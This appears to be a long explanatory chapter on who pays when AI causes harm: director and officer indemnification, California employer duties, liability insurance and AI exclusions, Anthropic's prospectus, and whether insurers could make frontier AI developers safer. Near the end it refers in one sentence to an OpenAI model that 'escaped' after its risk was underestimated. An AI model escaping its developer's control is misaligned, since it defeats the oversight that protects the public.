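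The company has less freedom to cover a director's or officer's liability when the company is the victim. In a *derivative suit*, shareholders sue a director or officer on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. As Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains, the company has no power to pay a judgment in such a suit, since it would only be paying itself. The company may cover the person's legal costs, but it needs the court's permission if the court finds the person liable to the company.

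A director or officer who defends a case successfully has a right to have the company pay the legal costs, and a dismissal can count as success even if the company paid to settle the case. Norton Waltuch traded silver for Conticommodity Services, and speculators sued them both after the silver market collapsed in 1980. The firm paid more than $35 million to settle, and the courts dismissed the claims against Waltuch, who had contributed nothing to the settlement. In 1996 a federal appeals court counted this as a success for Waltuch, so the firm also had to reimburse him for about $1.2 million in legal costs.

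Waltuch lost the other half of the case. He had spent about another $1 million fighting regulators, who fined him $100,000 and banned him from trading for six months. The firm had promised in its charter to cover such costs whether or not the person had acted in good faith, but the judges held that a Delaware company can't make that promise.

Legal bills come due years before anyone knows who will win. Section 145 therefore allows *advancement*, in which the company pays the lawyers as the case goes on and the individual promises to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. Most defendants need this protection before any other, because without it a manager with $300,000 in savings could run out of money before trial.

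Section 145 mostly lets companies choose whether to indemnify directors and officers, and many commit to doing so in advance. *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions Balancing the Protection of Directors and Officers*, an article by the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, describes large companies adopting broader protection than the statute requires. The standard agreement that Thomson Reuters publishes for lawyers obliges the company to indemnify a director or officer as fully as Delaware law permits and to advance costs. Start-ups do the same. The National Venture Capital Association's *Model Indemnification Agreement* (2020) covers both officers and directors, with optional wording to protect the investment fund that put a director on the board.

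The design software company Figma says in its *Indemnity Agreement* that it offers protection because competent people are increasingly reluctant to serve without it, and because the risk of litigation often bears no relationship to what they earn. The second reason is weaker at a leading AI company, where executives may hold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Exculpation and injured strangers

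Delaware companies can also prevent some claims. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation law lets a charter include an *exculpation* clause, which frees directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for careless decisions. Since 2022 the clause can cover senior officers too, though not in derivative suits. It cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal profit.

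A charter is an arrangement between a company, its managers and its shareholders, and it can't take away the right of an outsider, such as the warehouse owner, to sue. Garcia's claims against the founders of Character.AI and the Raines' claim against Altman would be the same whatever the companies' charters contained.

Exculpation does matter to shareholders who lose money because of an accident. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf for failing to oversee safety. Because of the exculpation clause, the shareholders had to allege bad faith, not just carelessness, and in 2021 a judge found that they had alleged enough for the case to go on. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid all of it to Boeing.

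### What California employers must pay

Moss and Adeyemi may have no indemnity agreement. Delaware companies can indemnify employees and agents, as Reed Smith's *Indemnification and advancement* (2020) notes, but only directors and officers have a right to recover their costs after a successful defence. California's labour law protects someone who works in San Francisco better than Delaware's corporation law does.

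Section 2802 of the California Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary expenses and losses, including legal costs and judgments, that result directly from doing the job or obeying the employer's directions. This applies even to unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Section 2804 voids any contract that waives this right.

California courts use much the same test to decide whether a loss came from doing the job as to decide whether an employer is vicariously liable. So if Larkfield is liable to the warehouse owner for Moss's carelessness, it will usually have to indemnify Moss as well. Ordinary carelessness doesn't forfeit the right to indemnity, though a manager who sabotaged a test out of spite would lose it.

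An engineer held personally liable for ordinary work should therefore end up paying nothing as long as the employer is solvent. Adeyemi doesn't have to rely on Larkfield's generosity or on a board's opinion about good faith. A salaried executive is also an employee and can invoke the same section, but an outside director can't.

California also has an older provision, section 2865, that makes an employee liable to the employer for losses from a "culpable degree of negligence". A company could in theory use it to recover money from Moss. It would have to explain to a court why section 2802 did not protect Moss, and it would also have to justify the lawsuit to the rest of its staff.

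Illinois requires employers to reimburse work expenses but exempts losses caused by the employee's own negligence, the losses an engineer would worry about most. Where no statute applies, agents acting within their authority have a common law right to indemnification, according to Open Casebook, but a company can contest that right more easily than a statutory one.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires, disclosed many of its private arrangements. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the 33 exhibits include the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust and an indemnification contract, the usual means of protecting directors and officers.

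Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. The indemnities aren't necessarily for executives. AI companies often promise to protect business customers from copyright suits, and those promises can also be unlimited.

The trustees are in a less familiar position than the directors because they can elect a majority of the board but don't run the company or sit on the board. Section 145 allows a company to indemnify people who serve another organisation, including a trust, at the company's request. Anthropic created the trust, so its lawyers could argue that the trustees qualify. However, Anthropic describes the trust as independent, so a plaintiff could question whether the trustees serve at its request. The trustees could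 avoid the argument by relying on a contract or on insurance of their own.

A company's promise to indemnify its executives protects them only if the company can pay. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. That would cover a $40 million judgment more than three thousand times, so its executives hardly need insurance for any ordinary lawsuit. However, Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A start-up with six months of cash could offer its executives far less protection.

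### Which insurance policy covers a death

*Directors' and officers' insurance* pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. One part of the policy reimburses the company for indemnifying them. Another part, Side A, pays the leaders directly when the company is insolvent or the law forbids it to pay. Section 145 lets companies buy insurance even against liabilities they have no power to indemnify, which is why insurers could pay the whole Boeing settlement.

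These policies commonly exclude claims for bodily injury, emotional distress and property damage. A family suing Altman over a death would therefore seek payment from OpenAI's *general liability insurance*, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property. The standard American form of this policy also covers directors and executive officers for their duties and employees for what they do in their jobs, so one policy may cover the company, the chief executive and the engineer.

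The same accident can lead to claims under both policies. If a chatbot contributed to a death, the family's claim would fall under the general liability policy. If the company's shares then collapsed and investors sued the executives for hiding the danger, that suit would fall under the directors' and officers' policy, whose bodily injury exclusion usually doesn't apply to investors' claims.

Some AI accidents fit neither policy well. Larkfield's spoiled medicines count as property damage, but the standard general liability form doesn't treat electronic data as property. Hugging Face's costs from the July break-in, or the scrambled bank records in Baker's example, would fall under a cyber policy or *errors and omissions insurance*, which covers financial losses from faulty professional work. A company with only general liability cover would have to pay such claims itself.

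Some states also limit which wrongs insurers can cover. Section 533 of the California Insurance Code bars cover for an insured person's wilful acts, though not for their negligence, and the state's courts don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. New York has a similar rule on punitive damages. Delaware is more permissive, and its Supreme Court held in 2021 that directors' and officers' insurance could cover even fraud. Who pays may therefore depend on which state's law governs the policy.

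These limits affect how plaintiffs plead. The Raines allege that OpenAI's conduct was deliberate, which could bring punitive damages, but if they proved only that, the insurers would have grounds to refuse payment. A plaintiff who wants insurance money therefore has reason to allege negligence as well. This matters little against a company as rich as OpenAI, but a small developer found to have caused harm deliberately might be unable to pay the victim without insurance.

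### Exclusions for AI

Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The insurance group W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, which applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

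Such an exclusion removes almost all of Larkfield's coverage, because the company makes only AI systems and an insurer could connect nearly any suit against its leaders to developing or deploying one. A supermarket that uses a chatbot to answer customers would lose coverage for only one of its many risks.

It isn't clear how widely insurers use AI exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An insurer that insisted on an exclusion could lose the customer to a competitor. Some specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures, which developers could try to buy if their other policies exclude AI liabilities.

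The available insurance looks small compared with the possible losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, but a person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Sellers reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

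### A $40 million judgment

Suppose Larkfield releases a model that contributes to several deaths, and a jury finds the company and Hale jointly liable for $40 million in compensation. They share a general liability policy with a $25 million limit. Hale has $8 million that a court could take. If Larkfield is insolvent, its creditors receive ten cents on the dollar.

| Situation | Insurer pays | Larkfield pays | Hale pays | Victims receive |
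|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, policy applies | $25 million | $15 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Solvent, AI exclusion | $0 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Insolvent, policy applies | $25 million | $1.5 million | up to $8 million | up to $34.5 million |
| Insolvent, AI exclusion | $0 | $4 million | up to $8 million | up to $12 million |

While Larkfield is solvent, the exclusion costs the company $25 million and Hale nothing. Larkfield doesn't need to indemnify Hale, because it owes the whole $40 million itself and paying the victims also clears Hale's debt to them. Section 145 would matter for Hale's legal costs, or if the victims had sued Hale alone.

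If Larkfield becomes insolvent, Hale's contract with it becomes one more claim on a bankrupt company, and Side A of the directors' and officers' policy probably won't pay because the claims against Hale are about deaths. The company's bankruptcy doesn't cancel the victims' claims against Hale. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have released the Sackler family, the owners of Purdue Pharma, from opioid claims without the claimants' consent.

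Hale would still pay at most $8 million of a debt that could reach $36 million. Hale could then file for personal bankruptcy, which normally wipes out debts for injuries caused by carelessness but not for wilful and malicious injuries. The victims would have to decide whether $8 million was worth years of further litigation while Hale spent part of it on lawyers.

Suppose that Larkfield is solvent but the jury adds $5 million in punitive damages against Hale personally. Under California law, the insurer can't pay them. Larkfield could reimburse Hale only if Hale had acted in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with the malice, oppression or fraud that a California jury must find before it awards punitive damages. This is the most likely way for the leader of a healthy company to lose money in a lawsuit. But Hale would appeal, and the parties could settle for a single sum from Larkfield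 with no mention of punishment, as New York City did after three of its police verdicts.

### How often directors have paid

The most thorough search for directors who did pay is *Outside Director Liability*, which the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner published in 2006. They searched for cases since 1980 in which outside directors (board members who aren't company executives) of American public companies had made out-of-pocket payments. Because settlements are often private, they also drew on what lawyers and insurers knew. They found 13 cases in 25 years, a period in which investors filed thousands of suits.

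The best-known personal payments by directors followed huge frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Ten former Enron directors paid $13 million of a $168 million settlement, and insurers paid the rest. Twelve former WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million and insurers $36 million. The trustee of New York State's pension fund, the lead plaintiff in the WorldCom case, insisted that the directors contribute personally. Most plaintiffs don't insist on this and take the insurers' money.

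Black, Cheffins and Klausner concluded that directors face a real financial risk only when the company is insolvent, the damages exceed the insurance, and the case against directors with money is strong. This situation is close to the third row of the table. They thought the time, aggravation and reputational damage of a lawsuit threatened directors more than the loss of money.

Their result applies imperfectly to AI companies. Outside directors are further from safety decisions than Hale or Moss, and investors brought most of the suits. The search could also have missed payments that everyone involved kept quiet, although even several times as many payments would still be few. Klausner and Jason Hegland later found that executives, who are much closer to the decisions, also seldom contributed to settlements in investors' class actions.

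The conditions under which individuals pay might be more common in AI than in the companies studied. A small developer could cause damage far beyond its insurance coverage, and an AI exclusion would leave it with no coverage at all. But none of the 13 cases shows what a jury would do to an executive after an accident that killed hundreds of people. Schwartz's police data don't show this either, though officers paid only about 0.02% of the money, which also suggests that individuals pay little.

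### Rules that forbid reimbursement

Legislators have sometimes tried to make the individual pay. A 1990 federal law lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, limit what banks pay on behalf of their staff. Under its regulations, a bank can't reimburse an executive for a civil penalty that a federal banking agency imposes, or for the legal costs of a case that ends in a penalty, a ban from banking or an order to stop the conduct. The bank may advance those costs if its board investigates and finds good reason, but the executive must agree to repay them if they lose.

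A bank may buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay an executive's legal costs. But in 2013 the FDIC reminded banks that they couldn't buy policies covering civil penalties, even if the executives reimbursed them for the premium.

The rule has made some people pay. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed to a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking over the millions of accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. The bank could not reimburse him for the penalty, which was more than the $13 million that ten Enron directors had paid in total.

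The Wells Fargo case also shows the limits of such a rule as a deterrent, since the ban on reimbursement was already in force while the bank's staff were opening the accounts. Executives may have thought a personal penalty too unlikely to worry about. The rule's wider effect is as hard to measure as the Park doctrine's, because it applies to every insured bank.

Other American rules also restrict who can pay an individual's penalty. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, forbids a company to pay an individual's fine directly or indirectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, usually requires people who settle with it to promise not to seek reimbursement for their penalties from employers or insurers.

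Workplace safety is the closest comparison with AI accidents. New Zealand's 2015 safety law voids insurance against fines, and New South Wales made it an offence in 2020 to provide or benefit from such insurance. Australia's High Court decided in 2018 that, even without a specific ban on reimbursement, a judge could order a construction union official to personally pay his $18,000 penalty for organising a blockade and accept no refund from the union.

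All these rules concern penalties owed to the state, not compensation owed to victims. If a law forbade Larkfield and its insurer to pay Hale's $40 million, and Hale were the only defendant, the victims would collect $8 million instead of $40 million. If Larkfield were jointly liable, the ban would have almost no effect, because Larkfield could pay its own debt, which would also clear Hale's. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act, which would void some companies' promises to cover their executives, has this problem. It would also leave in place California's duty to indemnify under section 2802, because that duty comes from a statute rather than a contract.

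A legislature that wanted Hale to lose money could leave the damages with Larkfield, add a separate penalty small enough for Hale to pay but large enough to notice, and ban employers and insurers from refunding it. Colorado's $25,000 cap for police officers is similar but lacks the ban. A regulator would have to enforce the ban. Bank examiners inspect banks' books and might notice a bonus that matched an executive's fine, but no American agency inspects AI companies' payrolls.

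## Whether companies and insurers would pass the cost on to decision-makers

An employer can quietly refund a manager's fine, but it can also cut the manager's pay or dismiss them. People who think company liability is enough expect a company that has paid for an accident to penalize managers in these ways without a court order. They also expect its insurer to demand safer conduct before the next accident. Companies and insurers in other industries have long done these things.

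### What companies did to the people responsible

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over its unauthorised accounts. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, most of them junior. Its leaders lost nothing until a week after senators publicly questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf. The board then cancelled $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million belonging to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. After an internal investigation, the board raised the totals to about $69 million for Stumpf and $67 million for Tolstedt. The board took roughly four times as much from Stumpf as the regulator did when it penalised him in 2020.

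The board acted because the scandal had become a national embarrassment. The $185 million the bank had to pay was less than 1% of its profit that year, too little to explain the board's decision.

General Motors (GM) sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its compensation fund accepted 124 claims over deaths. In 2014 GM dismissed 15 people and disciplined five more, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that a disproportionate number were in senior roles. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that information about the switch had not reached the most senior executives. He also described meetings where everyone nodded at a plan that nobody meant to carry out, and staff who took no notes on safety because they thought the company's lawyers didn't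 want any. GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case in 2015, and prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. He received no severance pay and gave up share awards worth about $14.6 million, but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

These companies did punish senior people, sometimes more heavily than a court would have. But all three cases led to hearings in Congress, and the punishments came years after the decisions. Larkfield's spoiled medicines would not lead to a hearing. If nobody outside the company asks who refused Adeyemi's fix, Moss's superiors can easily decide the accident was bad luck.

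Researchers have studied what happens to people responsible for false accounts more carefully than what happens to those responsible for accidents. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin traced 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2006, and found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the case. That figure covers only people a regulator had already named. After an engineering failure there may be no list of people held responsible, and it is harder to prove that a judgment was careless than that a number was false.

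Research on safety has looked more at what managers do beforehand. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found injury rates 5 to 15% higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that some managers cut back on safety to reach a target. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options had more product recalls. Options gain value when the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero, so they reward risk. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the earlier example of an executive with a launch bonus.

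### Pay and protection at AI companies

In April 2024, a US government review board criticised the security culture at Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells other developers' models, after hackers had read officials' email. Microsoft then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security goals. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Microsoft's board to reduce his cash bonus for the year, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million because most of it came in shares.

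A safety target also has to measure the right thing. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall injury statistics were good, and it called 2010 the best year for safety in its history. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low number of reported incidents could make a similar mistake, because one disaster barely changes the count. Its staff would also have a reason not to report incidents.

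Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have a policy for recovering executives' pay, and Anthropic will need one once its shares trade there. The policy has to cover bonuses that executives received in the previous three years because of an accounting error, whoever was at fault, and the company may not reimburse them. The policy would not apply if a model injured people but the accounts were correct. A board could write a similar clause for safety failures, with the same ban on reimbursement, but the exchanges don't require one.

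OpenAI's best-known recovery clause discouraged criticism of the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms. An engineer like Adeyemi could lose far more money under such a clause than in a lawsuit.

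California's frontier AI law now protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers, but legal protection can take years to help. In 2017 federal officials ordered Wells Fargo to pay $5.4 million to a manager it had dismissed in 2010 for reporting suspected fraud.

### Founders and large shareholders

Owning shares can give an executive the same financial reason to be careful as the company. In the earlier example, the $20 million safeguard made the company $30 million better off, assuming it could pay for any disaster, but the executive preferred the $500,000 launch bonus. If that executive owned 5% of the company, their share of the $30 million would be $1.5 million, so waiting would be worth more to them than the bonus. Any holding above about 1.7% would be enough, provided the executive still held the shares when a disaster happened.

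Owning shares doesn't encourage an executive to adopt the safeguard if the company can pay only $2 billion. The safeguard then costs the company $10 million more than it saves, so an executive who owns 5% would lose another $500,000 by adopting it. A large shareholding gives an executive a reason to care about the company's losses, but not about the losses that victims bear because the company can't pay.

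Anthropic's structure separates ownership from control. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on its dual-class shares, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose most of the directors, may not hold Anthropic shares directly. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote.

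This arrangement could protect a cautious founder, because public shareholders angry about a delayed launch could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out. It would protect a careless founder in the same way. The directors are best placed to discipline a founder, and trustees who hold no shares choose a majority of them. It is unknown whether the directors would dismiss a founder, and the trust's powers can be amended.

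The pledges also weaken founders' financial motives both to add the safeguard and to skip it. A founder who started with 5% would keep 1%, so the safeguard would be worth $300,000 to them instead of $1.5 million. That is less than the $500,000 bonus in the example, but a founder who is giving away billions probably cares little about a bonus of that size, and would also gain less from a rushed launch.

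### How an insurer can change what a company does

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reasons to prevent them. It can charge riskier customers more, leave them to pay the first part of each loss, inspect their work, require particular precautions, refuse a claim if they broke the policy's terms, or refuse to insure them at all. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* gives the example of car insurers, which offer advice and discounts to careful drivers (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024).

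Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, which means people take less care when somebody else will pay. If the chance of an accident was one in ten, the $400,000 fix for Larkfield's test machines would have saved the company an expected $600,000 without insurance. If a policy had covered the whole loss and its premium had depended only on Larkfield's revenue, the fix would have saved the company nothing. Making Larkfield pay the first $1 million of any claim would have restored only $100,000 of the $600,000 saving.

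When a disaster would cause more damage than a company could pay for, insurance can make the company more careful, depending on how the insurer uses the policy. The table continues the earlier example of a company that can pay $2 billion and a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Insurance | Saving on the company's own expected losses | Saving on the premium | Decision on the $20 million safeguard |
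|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | None | Launches without it |
| $2 billion, priced on revenue | $10 million | $0 | Launches without it |
| $2 billion, priced on risk | $10 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $2 billion, compulsory, and refused without the safeguard | $10 million | Cannot launch uninsured | Adopts it, if the launch is still worthwhile |

An insurer can set premiums to reflect a safeguard only if it can estimate how much the safeguard reduces the risk, but it can make the safeguard a condition of cover if it knows only that the safeguard is worth having.

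### Insurers of police departments

Most American cities outside the very largest buy liability insurance for their police or join a shared risk pool. Joanna Schwartz's research did not settle how those insurers used their influence. According to Jotwell, the cost of covering officers might simply become part of a budget line for insurance.

John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, interviewed people in the industry and summarised his findings in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016). Insurers wrote and updated police departments' policies, supplied training videos, and subsidised simulators in which officers practise deciding when to shoot. They reviewed internal documents and rode along on patrol. One insurer sent representatives undercover to bars where officers drank, to hear their gossip. Some insurers pressed departments to correct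 or dismiss officers who drew claims, and departments dismissed people of every rank up to chief.

In 2019 a police chief named Jimenez, who led a 48-member department, agreed to ban high-speed chases over traffic infractions and minor, nonviolent crimes, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by NCJA, an association for state and local criminal justice agencies. Jimenez said that without the ban, higher insurance premiums would have meant losing ten officers. The insurer had tied the department's premiums to a particular practice, and the chief, who could end that practice, would have had fewer officers if it had continued.

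An insurer can also decline to renew a policy. Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* quotes Rappaport calling this the "unspoken threat" behind the advice. After losing its insurance, Maywood, California, closed its police department in 2010 and handed policing to the county sheriff.

These accounts show insurers trying to change policing and departments complying. *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark 2026) is one of the few studies to measure whether policing actually improved. Vallejo, California, belonged to a risk pool that charged members mainly by payroll. By 2017 the city's liabilities were 266% of the expected level. When the pool sharply raised the amount that Vallejo had to pay out of its own funds, the city left, and from July 2018 it bought cover with a much larger deductible and fast-rising premiums. It also appointed a risk manager.

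Clark compared Vallejo with a weighted average of other Californian police agencies, chosen to match its earlier record. After several months, Vallejo was solving about 30 more violent crimes a month than the comparison predicted, an increase that nearly doubled its previous rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department opened itself rose from six to 12.

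The result is some evidence against the fear that liability pressure makes police passive, but it comes from one city and mainly measures solved crimes, not misconduct. Other events could also have changed the department. In February 2019, for example, Vallejo officers killed Willie McCoy, who had been asleep in his car, and the killing drew national attention.

Rappaport also identified where insurers do little. Small towns pay premiums too low to cover the cost of inspections, and some have policies with no deductible. The biggest cities usually insure themselves, although some buy cover against very large judgments, according to LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy. Insurers also struggle with wrongful convictions, which are rare and expensive and often come to light more than a decade after the misconduct. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, insurers sometimes ignore such risks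 and sometimes overreact to the latest large loss. Insurers could have charged more to departments that didn't record interrogations, but Rappaport knew of no insurer that did so.

Several of these difficulties apply to AI developers. The richest can self-insure, as the biggest cities do. An AI catastrophe, like a wrongful conviction, would be rare and expensive, though the harm would probably be discovered sooner.

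### Insurers of company leaders

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business of directors' and officers' insurance. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith (2007) concluded that these insurers neither monitored how companies were run nor controlled the cost of defending claims. Unlike insurers of property or workplace injuries, they did not make loss prevention a condition of cover, and they let customers choose their own lawyers (Insurance Journal, 2007).

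Part of Baker and Griffith's explanation is that managers choose the insurance and shareholders pay for it. A manager who wants protection has no reason to pick an insurer that asks awkward questions. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on their later book, describes them as finding that premiums didn't vary with risk either.

Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, adds that insurers can ignore even very bad management because they expect to recover their losses by charging the same company higher premiums in later years. Shareholders pay those premiums too, perhaps after the executive responsible has left. Verstein proposes requiring companies to change insurers periodically, so that no insurer could count on recovering its losses later.

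The contrast with policing suggests insurers influence a decision-maker most when someone with authority over that person pays the premium and wants it to fall. Jimenez faced losing officers, but a chief executive whose company buys the policy faces little comparable pressure and may be the person who approves the purchase.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry (second row of the table).

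Cyber insurers had little data on attacks, because companies didn't have to report most of them and preferred to hide them. Attackers also changed their methods, so the data soon became outdated. A surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers judged a company's security mainly from long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if the encryption was badly set up.

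Competition discouraged insurers from making more thorough checks, because they feared that intrusive ones would drive customers elsewhere, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Insurers also had a cheaper way to cut payouts. After an attack, an insurer might supply lawyers who kept the investigators' findings out of future lawsuits, which sometimes made it harder to learn what had gone wrong. Legal tactics like this can reduce a company's liability without making anyone safer, much as GM's staff reduced the evidence by not taking notes.

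Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, agrees about the lawyers but thinks the pessimism about monitoring is out of date. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some protections to require, such as two-factor authentication. Trout works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and so has an interest in the market's success, though the research predates the job.

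### Whether insurers could make frontier AI safer

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that when a company already takes enough care without insurance, insurance can only add moral hazard, but when it takes too little, an insurer may improve matters. Trout thinks leading AI developers take too little care against catastrophes because they are racing for market share, because competitors benefit from safety research they didn't pay for, and because founders tend to be overconfident. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry, so each has a reason to let the others pay for prevention.

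Trout also sees insurance as a partial answer to the problem of managers who leave before a disaster, because a premium puts part of the future loss on this year's accounts, while the person who took the risk is still there. Trout concedes that underwriters, who decide what insurers cover, can also favour this year's sales over later claims.

The evidence for the general theory is mixed, but Trout thinks the pattern is informative. In some studies, insurance against frequent, small pollution made companies more careless, while insurance against rarer, larger losses, such as oil spills or leaking storage tanks, seemed to reduce harm. Trout's best example is nuclear power, where a specialist insurer employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. In the 1970s insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which proved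 roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. But nuclear plants also have a strict government regulator, so the industry's improvement can't be attributed to insurers alone.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to repeat the history of cyber insurance. They disagree with Trout most about data. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies have little reason to publicise AI failures and that the technology changes too fast for old incidents to predict new ones. Trout answers that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that an insurer can attack a live AI model to find its weaknesses far more cheaply than anyone could stress-test a reactor. Such tests would help, but they don't show how often a weakness will lead to a disaster. OpenAI had better access to its own models than any insurer would have, and it still underestimated the model that escaped.

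Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers in an unregulated market to limit or exclude coverage of rare disasters, because so many businesses rely on the same few models that one failure could produce claims everywhere at once. Trout, on the other side of the debate, also expects exclusions. These are already spreading. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

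Trout would therefore make the few leading developers buy cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that no single developer owns. At that scale, an insurer would have to study the risk beforehand instead of learning from claims. In the table's example, $2 billion of accurately priced cover only just makes the safeguard worth buying, so the insurer's power to refuse cover would matter a great deal. Trout's case studies also give a reason for caution, because insurers did fairly well at pricing dangers they had recognised but were unprepared for September 11 and the long closures of the pandemic.

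The third difference is over competition, although both sides think it weakens insurers' checks. Trout says an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may also lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Trout's preferred solution is a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, in which AI companies would insure and inspect one another. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies offer cover jointly. Either way, there would probably be only one insurer, so a developer couldn't shop around for an easier inspection.

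Courts in negligence cases often judge care by industry practice, so a single insurer covering the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping ordinary practice undemanding. Trout favours strict liability for such disasters for this reason, whereas Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it rewards care. A mutual run by a handful of AI companies might also be lenient with its owners. Nuclear operators did set up effective self-regulation, but only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

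Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to set rules in advance, including compulsory audits, tests and reports of AI failures. They admit that regulators will also struggle to tell which safeguards work, but think mandatory reporting would at least produce the data that insurers never collected. They support California's focus on reporting, as does Trout, who thinks reporting makes mistakes harder to hide.

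Insurance can't replace liability, because a company that expects never to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to California's AI policy advisers and warned that safe harbours would stop insurance from reflecting the real risk. If SB 3444 protected Larkfield from claims over a catastrophe, its insurer would have little reason to inspect the company's safeguards against one.

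Neither side says much about individual engineers or managers, but whether the pressure reaches them depends on its form. A higher premium, like a settlement paid from a central budget, may never affect Moss. An insurance condition that bans testing hacking agents on machines with open internet access applies directly to Moss's work, and Adeyemi can cite it rather than just a personal opinion. A government rule banning this would have the same effect, and Larkfield couldn't avoid it by changing insurers.
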